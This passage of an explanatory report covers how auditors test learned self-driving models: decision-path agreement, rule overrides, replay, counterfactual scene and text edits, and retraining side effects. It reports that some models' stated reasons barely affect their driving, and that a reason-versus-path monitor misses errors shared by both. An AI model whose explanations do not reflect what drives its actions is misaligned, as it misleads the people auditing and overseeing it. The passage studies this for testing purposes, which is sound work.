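People outside the car would gain less. Commit2Drive's stated decision still differed from what the car did over the next 2.5 seconds in 52.4% of frames, because the model makes a new plan at every step. A firefighter who read "slow down" on a display would know the current plan but could not rely on the car to carry it out.

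Better agreement between a model's commentary and its plan also doesn't guarantee better driving. On both example routes, each model had one collision and scored 60. Over the full 220 routes, Commit2Drive scored 78.50. MindDrive scored 73.24 when Zhang and colleagues ran it themselves and 78.04 in its own published results. SimLingo, which also produces a commentary, scored 85.07 even though its commentary and plan disagreed on 49.3% of frames.

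### Adding two rules to Commit2Drive

The planner needs only a decision and a target, so a hand-written rule can supply them instead of the language model. Zhang and colleagues added two such rules without retraining. One makes the car stop or slow down for a red light in its lane, and the other makes it stop when a collision is close. On the ten-route subset, the driving score, which increases with progress and decreases with violations, fell from 53.09 to 51.57.

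That drop could be due to chance rather than the rules. In the example drives, a single collision took 40 points off a completed route, or 4 points off a ten-route average, so one fewer collision would have more than reversed the change. Zhang and colleagues estimate that chance moves MindDrive's score by about one point in a single run over all 220 routes. If the ten routes vary as much as the rest, chance would move their average by nearly five points. Engineers would probably need dozens of runs of each version to detect a real effect of 1.5 points.

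In the run Zhang and colleagues used to measure how fast the software responds, the rules issued 7,375 of the 26,209 decisions (28.1%). They do not say whether this was also the run they scored. The rules may have changed fewer than 28.1% of the decisions, because the language model might have chosen the same action in some cases. The simulator takes 20 steps a second, so an ordinary 30-second wait at a red light adds 600 rule-issued decisions.

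The experiment shows that a rule can reliably take over a learned planner, since the path followed the rule's decision in all but three of the 7,375 cases. Zhang and colleagues did not set out to test whether these rules prevent collisions. Rules clearly helped in TrafficSignBench, but there they covered exactly what the test measured, and the software had no uncertainty about which sign applied.

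### What an auditor can do with a learned driver

Suppose a car with a learned model drives into a coned lane, as Waymo's cars did. An auditor can begin by replaying the logged sensor data through the same version of the software to see whether the fault recurs and which objects the model detected. The fault may not recur if the model uses random numbers, as NVIDIA's does for every path. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same frames through SimLingo again, its planned decision changed on 7.3% of them. The car therefore has to log its random numbers too. Replay also cannot show how other drivers would have reacted to a different path, since the recording is fixed.

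A simulator can supply those reactions, but one run is not enough. Zhang and colleagues ran MindDrive twice on each of 219 routes, and on 27 of them it succeeded once and failed once.

An auditor can find out what the model responded to by changing one feature of the scene and leaving the rest alone. Smirnova and colleagues did this by hiding the identity of the signs from their retrained planner in 580 scenes. Its success rate fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, so it had been using the signs. At pedestrian crossings it still obeyed every time, because it could respond to the road markings and the people. An auditor who tested only crossings might wrongly conclude that the planner ignores signs.

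Editing camera images is harder. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) erased the object mentioned in a model's explanation, in 425 cases across three models. They had to discard images where traces remained, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights.

Running many variants of a scene, with different speeds, lanes and traffic, can reveal faults that one replay would miss. Smirnova and colleagues made ten variants of each map. The method covers only the features that testers thought to vary, so ten thousand scenes with traffic cones may include none where the wind has blown half of them over.

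### Testing a stated reason

The auditor can also compare the model's stated reason with its path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a monitor that makes this comparison while the car is driving. The comparison misses any error that affects both the reason and the path. If the model overlooks a pedestrian, it may write that the road is clear and drive on, and the two will match.

A match also does not show that the reason had any influence, since both may come from the same images. Manalu and colleagues tested for influence by editing the text. They might replace a reason for stopping for a pedestrian with a statement that the road is clear, keep the images the same, and measure how far the path moves. Any change of wording can shift the path a little, so they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase:

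$$\Delta = d_{\text{changed meaning}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

For example, if reversing the reason moved the path by 50 cm and rewording it moved the path by 40 cm, only 10 cm would be due to the change in meaning. In four models, including Alpamayo-R1 and a later version, changing the meaning had a small effect compared with blanking out the cameras. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the models' reasons are only weakly connected to the driving.

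This is a problem for an auditor, because a sensible reason in the log may have had little to do with the crash. It is less clearly bad for safety, because if the text wrongly describes the road as clear while the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should act on the cameras. Commit2Drive has the opposite weakness. Its planner nearly always follows its decision, so it will usually do so even when the decision is wrong.

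Another option is to ask the model questions about the scene. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) puts causal questions to ten driving models and three general ones. A correct answer shows that the model can explain the scene, but not that its planner used the explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model called ORION gave answers about a hazard that contradicted its own perception software, the answers were wrong in 84% of the cases they could score. When the two conflict, an auditor should usually trust the perception log more than the model's answer.

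### Why retraining can change behaviour elsewhere

After an auditor finds a fault, engineers may retrain the model with more examples of the right behaviour. The same weights help produce the car's path in every scene, so an adjustment that makes the car stop for coned-off lanes may also make it hesitate beside a row of bollards. When Smirnova and colleagues retrained PlanT-2 to obey signs, its collision rate fell from 43.3% to 12.0% and its efficiency score fell by half. Most of the change was probably welcome, but engineers cannot count on side effects being good. Waymo's school-bus failures followed an update to how its software predicted the behaviour of other road users.

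A total score can hide changes in which scenes a driving system fails after retraining. Two versions may each pass 99% of 10,000 scenes yet have none of their 100 failures in common. Engineers therefore need to compare the versions scene by scene, and to repeat the runs to separate the effects of retraining from chance. Corrections also need checking on the road, as NHTSA's recall query about school buses shows.

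Engineers can limit the side effects of training by freezing most of the network. When Zhang and colleagues trained Commit2Drive to state its decisions, they froze the weights that determine its path, so they could train the link between decision and speed without changing the path it chose.

Engineers can change a rule stored outside the network without retraining the network. Manas and colleagues describe an experimental system that looks up the law when the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights. A language model interprets the law and advises the planner to stop. If the law changed, engineers could update the stored text, and an auditor could then concentrate on scenes where the new text applies. However, the language model might misread the text, and the planner might not follow the advice.
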